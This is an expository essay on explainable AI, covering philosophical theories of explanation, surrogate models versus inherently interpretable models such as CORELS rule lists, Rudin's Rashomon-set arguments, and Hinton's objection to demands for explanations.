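# What an explanation of an AI system's output should provide, and whether human-readable rules are the right target

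## What people ask for when they ask why an AI system gave an output

An explanation of an AI system's output answers the question of why the system gave that output. This question is hardest to answer for systems that learn from examples, because no programmer specified the steps from input to output. People who ask it want different things, which causes much of the disagreement about explainable AI.

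A bank might use a model to judge loan applications and, based on its output, refuse an applicant who earns £32,000 a year, owes £15,000 and opened her first credit account two years ago. If she asks why, she may want to know what to change before she applies again. She may also suspect that the bank holds a false record about her, and want to contest it. A regulator who takes up her complaint may want to know whether her race played a part.

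Suppose a car brakes because its vision network, a program that classifies objects in camera images, correctly reports a pedestrian ahead. An engineer may still want to know why the network reported one. If it responded to the person, it will probably work on the next street too, but if it responded to the painted crossing under the person's feet, it may miss someone who steps out between parked cars.

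### How a trained network holds what it has learned

Suppose that both systems are neural networks. (Credit models are often simpler. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression, which weighs each feature and adds up the results, as Zachary Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018).) A network consists of nodes arranged in layers. An image enters as a list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel, and a loan application enters as a list of numbers such as income, debts and age of accounts. Each node takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

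*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The result *a* goes to nodes in the next layer. The last layer typically gives a probability for each possible answer.

A neural network's weights start out as more or less arbitrary numbers. A training program compares the network's answers with the right answers for a large set of examples, and shifts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. Engineers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but training sets the weights. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown and not built.

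Anyone who has the file can read every weight, recompute any output, and change any number along the way to see what follows. But they cannot tell from a weight of −0.37 what it contributes to refusing a loan. Because *f* is nonlinear, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, and no single weight records that dependence. For example, a debt of £15,000 might count heavily against an applicant with a short credit history and hardly at all against one with a long history.

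### Three meanings of "the rule behind the output"

Our applicant might ask the bank for the rule behind her refusal. If she means a rule that the system executes, the bank's software almost certainly contains one. As Zachary Lipton describes, most deployed models feed their output into a decision rule. A spam filter, for example, discards every message whose predicted probability of being spam passes some threshold. The bank's version, written by a programmer, might be "refuse if the estimated probability of default exceeds 8 per cent". That rule is of little use to the applicant, because she wants to know where her estimate came from, and it came from the model's weights. The complete list of weights is also, in a sense, a rule that the system executes, but it is not human-readable. A human-readable rule is an if-then statement, or a short list of them, that a person can read and apply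 by hand to get the system's output.

She could also mean a rule that only matches the outputs. Suppose an analyst finds that "refuse if debts exceed 40 per cent of income" gives the network's answer in 950 of 1,000 past decisions. Researchers call a simpler model a surrogate when they fit it to imitate a complex one and offer it as an explanation. The philosopher Andrés Páez, who criticizes calling such models scientific explanations in *Axe the X in XAI*, describes the aim as finding an interpretable model *M* such that *M*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for a given model *f*. The formula requires *M* to approximate the outputs of *f*, but not to compute them the same way, so the bank's network may never compute a ratio of debt to income.

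Or she could mean a norm that would justify the output, such as "lend only to people who are likely to repay" or "never count an applicant's race". A justification is a reason an output is right or permissible, and it can differ from the output's cause. Zachary Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier might learn to label everything orange as a basketball. On such pictures its answers are correct, and the presence of a basketball justifies them, but the colour caused them. The same distinction applies to the car that braked for the painted crossing.

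A bank that tells the applicant "we lend to people who are likely to repay" has stated a norm but hasn't explained why the model placed her outside that group. If she mistakes the norm for the cause, she will leave with a false belief about her case.

### What philosophers have counted as an explanation

Philosophers of science have long argued about what an explanation is, and their theories support different replies to the applicant.

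The modern discussion starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which holds that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and particular conditions. Its opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises, because the glass warms and expands first, and mercury expands more than glass once the heat reaches it. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, which must be true, be testable, and include general laws that the deduction needs. An argument that meets these requirements could have predicted the event if someone had assembled it in time, so the paper treats explanation and prediction as having the same logical form.

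For the loan, such an argument might run:

- The model refuses every applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income.
- This applicant's debts are 47 per cent of her income.
- Therefore the model refuses her.

The deduction is valid, but with the analyst's rule as its first premise it fails the requirement of truth, because the rule is wrong about 50 applicants in 1,000. The rule is therefore not a law of the model's behaviour, even though it gets her case right.

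Truth and valid deduction are not enough for an explanation either, as Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example shows. A pole of height *h*, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length *s* = *h* / tan θ. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the laws of optics, and that deduction explains the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow, the angle and the same laws, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. In the loan case, likewise, if the bank refuses exactly those applicants whose estimated risk exceeds 8 per cent, then her refusal and that rule together entail that her estimate exceeded 8 per cent, but the refusal did not raise the estimate. Philosophers still dispute what gives explanation its direction. James Woodward proposes that its basis in the world is certain patterns of statistical independence,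 and *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes* (Elliott and Lange, 2021) responds to his proposal.

Woodward's own account of explanation begins from causes, and treats a cause as something that makes a difference. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, ties explaining an outcome to showing how it would have changed under an intervention on something else. Lengthening the pole would lengthen the shadow, whereas shortening the shadow by tilting the ground would leave the pole alone, so the direction comes out right. For the applicant, an explanation would be a true statement of this kind: had her debts been £12,000, with everything else as it was, the model would have approved the loan. (Statements of which change in the input would have changed the output go by the name of counterfactual explanations.)

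The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* restrict the simple version of the test to cases with a single causal path and no back-up causes. Suppose that her debts alone would have led to a refusal, and that her short credit history alone would have done so too. Then lowering only the debts or lengthening only the history would not change the decision, so the simple test would count neither as a cause, even though both were.

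An explanation also has to make clear what a factor makes a difference to. Zachary Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. This may change their score without changing whether they can pay, so the ratio can explain a refusal without explaining the risk.

Another group of philosophers started from biology, where researchers usually describe how something works and rarely cite laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a set-up condition to a finishing one. In their account of the synapse, one neuron releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors and change the charge of the next cell. A complete description connects each stage to the next. If someone draws a mechanism as A → B →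 C, they explain it by saying what activity each arrow stands for, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say this for one of the arrows.

This requires more than difference-making does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Likewise, the statement about £12,000 of debt is true but doesn't reveal how the network reached the refusal. A mechanistic explanation would follow the applicant's figures through the layers and say what the network computes from them at each stage, up to the estimate that crossed the threshold. How much detail it would need is unsettled. Carl Craver has faulted the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse for leaving out how the channels in the cell membrane open and close, while his critics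 reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better.

In the remaining tradition, philosophers analyse the question before the answer. Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton (not to be confused with Zachary Lipton) both stressed that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. The applicant's debts may explain why the model refused her rather than approving her. They cannot explain why it refused her but approved her brother, who also owes £15,000 on the same income. That explanation must be something in which the two differ, perhaps the length of her credit history. If the question is why the bank refused her outright rather than offering her a smaller loan, the answer may be that it sells no smaller loans, which has nothing to do with the model.

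Van Fraassen went further and held that the context of a question also determines what kind of fact is relevant to it. Even so, explanation need not depend entirely on the audience. Woodward and Ross (2025), in *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, would call a theory thoroughly pragmatic only if it claims that explanations have a contextual element that remains even after the context is spelled out. Contrasts do not meet that test. Once the applicant has said that she is comparing herself with her brother, the reason their outputs differed is a fact about the model and does not depend on her interests.

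### Whether these accounts fit neural networks

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) think that people who work on explainable AI have wasted effort inventing new notions of explanation. They argue that four existing accounts apply to neural networks just as they do to anything else in science: Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive account, a statistical version that Hempel added later, Wesley Salmon's account in terms of causal processes and their interactions, and the account in terms of mechanisms.

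Their main argument is that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the thing explained any less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis. Suppose an output *x* follows deductively from a law *L* and some observations *E*. If *L* is replaced with a hundred more detailed laws that jointly entail it, *x* still follows, and the argument is still an explanation of the same kind, however tedious. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

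Erasmus and colleagues apply deductive explanation to a network that hospital and university researchers in Massachusetts built to rate the density of breast tissue in mammograms, using 58,894 images from 39,272 women. The network has 18 layers, and it agreed with expert ratings on a four-point scale in 77 per cent of test cases and 90 per cent of cases in a clinic. A deductive explanation of one of its ratings would list the weights, the connections and the numbers that encode the image, add the law that the network assigns an image to its most probable class, and derive the rating. Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody could take in such a list, but they attribute this to the limits of our understanding rather than to a flaw in the explanation. They hold that people can explain things they don't understand, and that interpretation means turning an explanation into one that is easier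 to understand.

Páez replies that the thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every event has an explanation in that sense. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true account in words or symbols. Some of his objections to the second reading are much stronger than others.

One objection is that nobody can verify which weights produced an output. This is true for the applicant, who will never see the weights, but not for anyone who holds the model. The objection starts from the fact that deep networks are not identifiable in the statistician's sense, meaning that even a very large training set would not rule out all settings of the weights but one. Many settings would have fitted the bank's data, but only one is stored on the bank's computer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take it as the starting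 point of their field that researchers know the weights and can compute the output for any input.

A better objection is that a trained network contains no laws. Hempel required laws to have a general form, which ruled out a mere conjunction of particular facts, and Páez considers a list of weights to be such a conjunction. Yet the function those weights define covers every possible application, including those never submitted. Páez himself calls models "akin to a law of nature" for that reason when he argues that the four accounts cannot explain a whole model. It seems fairer to say that the function is general over its inputs but narrow in every other way, since it holds for only one network, and only until the bank retrains it.

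He also argues that causal accounts do not apply because the signals passing between nodes are numbers, not physical quantities, so talk of causes is only an analogy. If that were right, nobody could say what caused a spreadsheet to show the wrong total. Changing a stored number in a running network changes its output, which is enough for a causal claim on Woodward's account. Páez in fact remarks that a counterfactual account would have suited the case better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues picked. Machamer and colleagues warn against thinking of mechanisms only as things that push and pull, though they limit their own claims to neurobiology and molecular biology.

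Páez's argument is strongest on the statistical account. Saying that the mammogram network is usually right, given how its makers trained it, explains its record but not how it reached a particular rating.

The accounts mostly seem to apply, but this is only a modest point in favour of Erasmus and colleagues, because they and Páez agree that a full list of weights leaves people without understanding. They disagree about what can provide it. Erasmus and colleagues want explanations that represent the world accurately. Páez measures understanding by what a person can do with it, such as predict what would happen if things were different or repair the system, and he accepts a surrogate that is only "true enough" if it gives people that ability. He might therefore accept the analyst's 40 per cent rule even if it were not strictly true, while Erasmus and colleagues would require it to be true.

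### What interpretability is supposed to be for

If understanding depends on use, the uses matter. Zachary Lipton reviewed the research on "interpretability" and found that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that they wanted interpretability for aims with little in common.

Some people who ask why a model gave an output want to know whether to trust it. If trust only means confidence that the model will perform well, accuracy on a fair test should provide it, and interpretability adds nothing. Others want to use the model to find possible causes in the world, as when an association between smoking and lung cancer suggests something to investigate. Others worry about what happens when a model is used in new conditions. In a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, presumably because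 hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients might have lost the care that kept them alive. Some people want information to help them make a decision, which a system can provide by showing a doctor similar past cases without revealing how it works. Others want to know whether a model is fair, since ordinary accuracy scores give little assurance that it does not discriminate by race.

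The engineer with the braking car needs to know how it will behave in new conditions, the regulator needs to know whether decisions are fair, and the applicant wants to know what to do next or what to contest. An explanation that satisfies one of them may not help the others, so calling a model "interpretable" is not very informative without specifying for whom and for what purpose.

Explanations also differ in method. Zachary Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model and may not show how it works. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each input, weight and step has a plain meaning, or that the training method provably settles on a unique solution. A model can have one of these forms and lack another. A decision tree with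 thousands of branches has readable parts, but nobody can hold it all in mind, so a compact neural network may be more transparent in that respect. People have none of these forms of transparency. When a loan officer explains a refusal, the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

### Same outputs, different steps

An explanation can be accurate about what a system does but wrong about how it does it. Behavioural faithfulness is how often an explanation correctly predicts the system's outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is how closely the steps in the explanation match the steps the system actually takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this stricter notion for neural networks. An explanation written as a procedure, when run on inputs of a given kind, produces an intermediate result *s*ᵢ for each layer *i*. The explanation is explanatorily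 faithful to the extent that these results are close to the network's own intermediate values *x*ᵢ on the same inputs.

Two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can show the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. The first adds the numbers in turn, so for *n* = 4 its running total is 1, then 3, then 6, then 10. The second multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result, so it computes 20 and then 10. Both programs return the same answer for every *n*. As an explanation of the second program, the first has perfect behavioural faithfulness but almost no explanatory faithfulness, because the second reaches its answer by different steps.

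If both programs run on a machine that cannot store a number above 9,999, they still agree for every *n* up to 99. At *n* = 100, the running total reaches 5,050, but the other program fails because it has to store 10,100. Someone who tested only the first 99 cases could conclude that either program described the other, with no warning that they would differ at the next one.

Two lending models can differ in the same way. If one responds to income and the other to the applicant's postcode, they could agree on nearly everyone in the bank's records but disagree about a high earner who has just moved to a poor district. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that many algorithms can achieve the same input-output function, so success at a task does not reveal how a model does it. The paper adds that behaviour is still evidence about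 mechanisms, especially at edge cases and in patterns of breakdown. For example, an observer who knows the machine's limit can infer from the failure at 100 that the program stored something larger than the answer.

How closely an explanation must match the model's internal workings depends on what the person is asking. If the bank will use the same model next month, the applicant can act on a statement that correctly describes only the model's outputs for people like her. The engineer needs a more faithful explanation, because she has to know how the car will behave on streets where nobody has tested it.

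There are four views on how an explanation should meet these demands. Advocates of inherently interpretable models would have the bank replace the network with rules that people can read. Such models are small or structured enough that a person can read them and see how they reach each output. Critics of the demand for human-readable rules argue that it misunderstands what an explanation is, because a system can be good at a task without following any rule short enough to write down. Those who start from the person affected hold that an explanation should give her reasons she can use to contest the decision or get a different one next time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hold that an explanation should identify the parts inside the network, and the causal interactions among them, that produced the output, and that interventions on those parts should confirm the explanation.

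## The case for models whose rules people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would have the bank replace its network. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should build a model they can read instead of trying to explain a black box. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

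Rudin came to this view while working on New York City's power grid, starting in 2007. Her team had to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using cable records dating back to the 1880s and tickets typed by dispatchers. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she recalls that complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. In an interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says that accuracy then became much better than it had been with the black boxes. The corrected data might have helped the complex methods too, but the team found the errors by discussing the simple models.

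### Rudin's dilemma

Suppose the bank keeps its network and gives the applicant the analyst's rule about debts above 40 per cent of income. Rudin objects to any such surrogate. If its decisions always matched the network's, the bank could use it instead of the network. If they sometimes differ, the surrogate misdescribes the network in those cases, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin concludes that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either.

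She adds that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could match such a model fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 about COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that the scores depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may not depend on race except through those correlations. She prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather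 than explanations.

The dilemma is a problem for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but an explanation can be partial without being false. "With debts of £12,000, the model would have approved you" may be true of the network, and the bank can check it by running the network again. That one statement can't be used to decide other applications, so it can't replace the network. Rudin objects that explanations of this sort leave out too much.

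A readable model avoids the problem because the explanation is the model. Rudin imagines a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of a list of conditions, such as "credit history too short and at least one bad past trade" or "at least four bad past trades". The list could contain hundreds of conditions, but the lender would only have to show an applicant one that she met, and it would be a true and sufficient reason for her refusal. (If she met two, removing one would not get her the loan.)

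### How a computer learns a rule list

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that learns such lists from data. They ran it on records that ProPublica had collected from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years. It produced this list:

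- If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Those rules are the entire model. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone who reads the list can see this and object to it.

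CORELS begins with a stock of candidate conditions, such as "aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences", that hold for enough people in the data to be worth considering. It then looks for the best selection and order. The predictions follow automatically, since each rule predicts whichever outcome was more common among the people it catches. The best list is the one that minimises

*R* = (share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

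where *λ* is the price of a rule. If *λ* is 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

With 100 candidate conditions there are about 9 billion ordered lists of five, too many for the program to try, so it eliminates most of them in large groups. A person's prediction comes from the first rule that applies, so rules added at the end cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 330 of 1,000 people, which gives *R* = 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. If another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 350 people, its *R* will be at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37 whatever rules follow, so the program can discard every list that begins with those two rules. It can also discard any list with a rule that catches fewer than 1 per cent of the cases, because such a rule adds 0.01 to *R* and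 can't reduce the share of people misclassified by that much.

Once the program has examined or discarded every list, the best one it has found is provably optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that in tests with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

The proof matters because older programs could fail without anyone knowing why. CART, a 1984 program that builds decision trees, chooses one split at a time and does not search for the best tree overall. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of its creators, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, which may have missed a better tree. If CORELS does badly, no other list made from the same conditions would have scored better on the training data. The proof does not extend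 to new people, so Angelino and colleagues also tested their lists on cases held back from training.

They found that optimal lists were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, and Rudin reports that the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the list uses age, sex and prior offences. The COMPAS questionnaire is so long that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). Rudin notes that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

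Matching COMPAS is only weak evidence for readable rules, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin suspects that people could read it if its owner published it. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are a stronger comparison, and they did no better than the list either. In a talk at the University of Oxford, Rudin said that every method her group tried on the problem performed about the same. This suggests that the records contain only a little information about who will be arrested, and that three rules capture most of it. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on their lists, which do not identify causes or account for the different consequences of wrongly predicting an arrest and wrongly predicting none.

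### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Many people in machine learning believe that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. DARPA, the American military research agency, illustrated this belief with a chart in its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

A competition on loan data gave her a chance to test the belief. In 2018 FICO invited researchers to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default, and then to explain it. Rudin's group submitted a readable model instead, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, later compared several kinds of model on the same 23 features:

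| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The last model, the readable one, scores the applicant on several groups of features, such as past delinquencies, and combines the scores. Results varied by about two percentage points from one test set to another, so the order of the models means little. A decision tree with only seven leaves also reached about 72 per cent.

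The data seem to come from an unusually risky group of borrowers, with defaulters and non-defaulters in equal numbers. Still, a bank that paid for the neural network would have gained nothing from it on these data.

The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an external estimate of each borrower's risk, the boosted trees' error rose by 18 per cent and the additive model's by only 1 per cent. So even though the models are about equally accurate, the bank can't keep the boosted trees and give the applicant a reason from the additive model, because that reason is true only if the additive model made the decision.

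### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which people give conflicting accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that fit a dataset about equally well. If *F* is a class of models, *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the data, and *f̂* is the model with the least error, then the Rashomon set is

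{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + *θ* }

where *θ* is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best lending model is wrong 26 per cent of the time and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 27 per cent of the time.

Rudin and her collaborators argue that noise, meaning randomness in the outcome, makes this set large, and that a large set is likely to contain simple models. For example, two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one loses her job.

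Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace how this happens, beginning with the variance of a model's errors. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 per cent of cases. Its loss on each case is 0 or 1, so the variance of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then flips 20 per cent of the outcomes, the model will be wrong on 26 per cent of cases (8 per cent that it still gets wrong and 18 per cent that it used to get right), and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises whenever each outcome flips independently with the same probability, below one half, and they extend the result to some less uniform kinds of noise.

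Higher variance makes the error on training data a worse guide to the error on new cases. For a finite class of models, they show that with probability at least 1 − *δ* the second exceeds the first by no more than

(2/3*n*) log(*N*/*δ*) + √((2*σ*²/*n*) log(*N*/*δ*))

for every model whose true error is close to the best. Here *n* is the number of training cases, *N* is the number of such models, and *σ*² is the largest variance among them. An analyst who sees a large gap will usually switch to a simpler class of models, which is less prone to fit the noise. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the standard procedure for choosing the size of a decision tree picked shallower trees.

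Simpler classes of models contain a larger fraction of good models. Semenova and colleagues call this fraction the Rashomon ratio, and in tests on 19 datasets they found that it fell as models became more complex. They also prove that, under several conditions, the ratio is larger for trees of depth *d* than for trees of depth *d* + 1. Roughly, an extra layer of questions adds bad trees faster than good ones. The proof requires that the features be yes-or-no questions, that there be fewer than 2 to the power 2*ᵈ* of them, and that every branch grow to full depth. Each leaf of every good tree must classify at least *θn* more training cases correctly than incorrectly. There must also be at least *d* features so uninformative that no tree built from them alone is good.

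The final step comes from Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). Suppose every complex model lies within some distance *δ* of a simple one, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. Then a ball of radius *δ* around a good complex model must contain a simple model. If the Rashomon set can hold many such balls without overlap, it contains at least one simple model for each ball. Rudin and colleagues consider this distance assumption reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones.

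The argument makes it plausible that noisy problems have simple solutions, but doesn't guarantee one for every dataset. If the outcome depended on a complicated combination of fifty features, there might be no short tree near any good model. The formula also shows that the gap shrinks as *n* grows, so a lender with ten million records could justify a more complex model than one with ten thousand, even if their customers were equally unpredictable. And a simpler model isn't always readable. A tree of depth 12 is simpler than one of depth 15, but it is still hard to read.

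Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that their link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds. In the AIhub interview, Rudin makes the stronger claim that "under very general conditions", simple models will perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. The 2023 theorems do not establish this, although the results on loans and arrests are consistent with it.

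The same reasoning suggests that replacing a network may be easier than explaining it. A network always gives the same application the same answer, so its outputs contain no noise. A surrogate has to reproduce the network's complicated function, so Rudin and colleagues expect it to lose accuracy as it gets simpler. A replacement only has to predict who will default, which the network cannot do perfectly either.

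### The pneumonia patients

A standard argument for readable models comes from a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients might develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. According to Aaron Bornstein in Nautilus, the team tried several methods, including neural networks and a program that produced decision trees with readable rules. The neural networks were the most accurate. But when the researchers and doctors read the rules, they found one that would have sent home patients with asthma, whom doctors know to be extremely vulnerable to complications.

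The rule reflected a real pattern in the records. The hospital's policy was to send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and this worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications.

The error was discovered because the rule was readable and a doctor knew that it was wrong. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading the networks' weights. Testing the networks on more of the hospital's records would not have exposed it either, because patients with asthma did well in those records too.

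The hospital could perhaps have used the rules to find the problem and then corrected the more accurate network. But the network may have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules did not contain, and the doctors would have had no way to look for them.

Caruana and colleagues offered a model that doctors could inspect and correct. It added up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, and doctors could view each of the 56 contributions as a graph. Predicted risk rose quickly after the age of 67, jumped at 86 and fell after 100, perhaps because doctors change how aggressively they treat patients at those ages. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could set its contribution to zero. The researchers found that models of this kind could compete with random forests and neural networks on datasets with a moderate number of meaningful features.

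Some users will give up accuracy for a readable model if they have to. Bornstein also reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built a neural network for an insurance company and offered it a rule-based model as well. The company chose the rules, although they were less accurate and every percentage point mattered to it. Neither case refutes Rudin, who claims only that readable models need not be less accurate. Both predate CORELS, so they do not show how well an optimal rule list would have performed.

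Rudin has proposed a law against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In 2018 she saw the business model as a major obstacle, because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. In an interview with Gulan (2026), she says the biggest barrier is the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. The stronger proposal would not have settled the choice in Pittsburgh if the best readable model had remained less accurate than the networks. Someone would still have had to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable model, and that decision depends partly on whether reading the model helps the people who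 use it.

### Images and language

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns measure things people understand, such as age, debt or number of prior offences. With images, anyone could apply a rule such as "if the brightness of pixel 4,017 is below 80, report a pedestrian", but they would learn almost nothing from it about why a self-driving car braked.

The argument from noise does not help much here either. Rudin observes that a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the right label is not random. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and says her theory explains why they have not done the same for noisy data. Some problems fall in between, such as predicting from a mammogram whether a woman will develop cancer in the next few years. The inputs are still pixels, but the outcome is noisy because it is uncertain whether she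 will develop cancer.

For images, Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, working with Rudin, added a layer to the network that stores parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head or feathers of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, then classifies the bird by a weighted sum of the similarities. A user can see which parts of the photograph the network matched to which prototypes, and how much each match counted. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

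This is more informative than a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that affected the output. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The prototypes are also part of the calculation, so there is no question of whether they match it. However, the layers that prepare the image for comparison are still an ordinary network. The user learns that the network scored this throat as similar to that one, but not whether the score depended on the colour, the texture or the background. Nobody could apply the model by hand, so it doesn't supply a human-readable rule.

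Rudin's group has applied related ideas to medicine. In HealthExec's *Prominent tech scholar*, she says that the group's interpretable networks for mammography are as accurate as black boxes. She told AIhub that she and her collaborators had found a kind of asymmetry between the breasts that can predict cancer years in advance.

Rudin and colleagues would make readable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, but allow exceptions where a model is 100 per cent accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build a readable one. In the AIhub interview, Rudin accepts black boxes for labelling pictures of dogs, and for outlining organs in medical scans if a person can correct the result. A black box is harder to justify in the braking car, because its mistakes can kill and nobody checks its output before the car acts. The car would qualify for an exception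 only if engineers had no practical way to build a readable vision system that worked as well.

Rudin claims less about language than about any other area. She told Gulan that it was now the toughest frontier, and in August she said that researchers "currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. If the bank used a language model to judge the applicant's letters, Rudin could recommend a scoring system based on the applicant's credit record, but she could not offer a readable model to judge the letters.

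## The case that asking for rules mistakes what an explanation is

Rudin treats the lack of readable models for images and language as a problem for research to solve. For Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the lack is no surprise. In an interview with WIRED in 2018, he opposed making companies explain how their AI systems work. His argument ran roughly like this:

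- People cannot say how they do most of the things they do.
- If there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.
- A demand for an explanation therefore forces someone to make up a story.
- Regulators should instead judge AI systems by how well they perform.

The second premise has a long history of failure. For more than 50 years, most AI researchers were convinced that AI had to work like logic, by applying rules of inference to strings of symbols. *AI may soon outsmart humans*, a PoliticsHome article that appears to be by Hinton, recounts this history and concludes that the approach failed.

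The other steps are weaker. Even if people cannot explain themselves, researchers may be able to explain a network, because they can read and change every number inside it. The third step also assumes that a true explanation must be a simple rule. Suppose an engineer edits the painted crossing out of the camera image, and the network no longer reports a pedestrian. She has learned something true about why it reported one, without finding a rule or making up a story. The last step follows only if nobody needs an explanation of a system that performs well.

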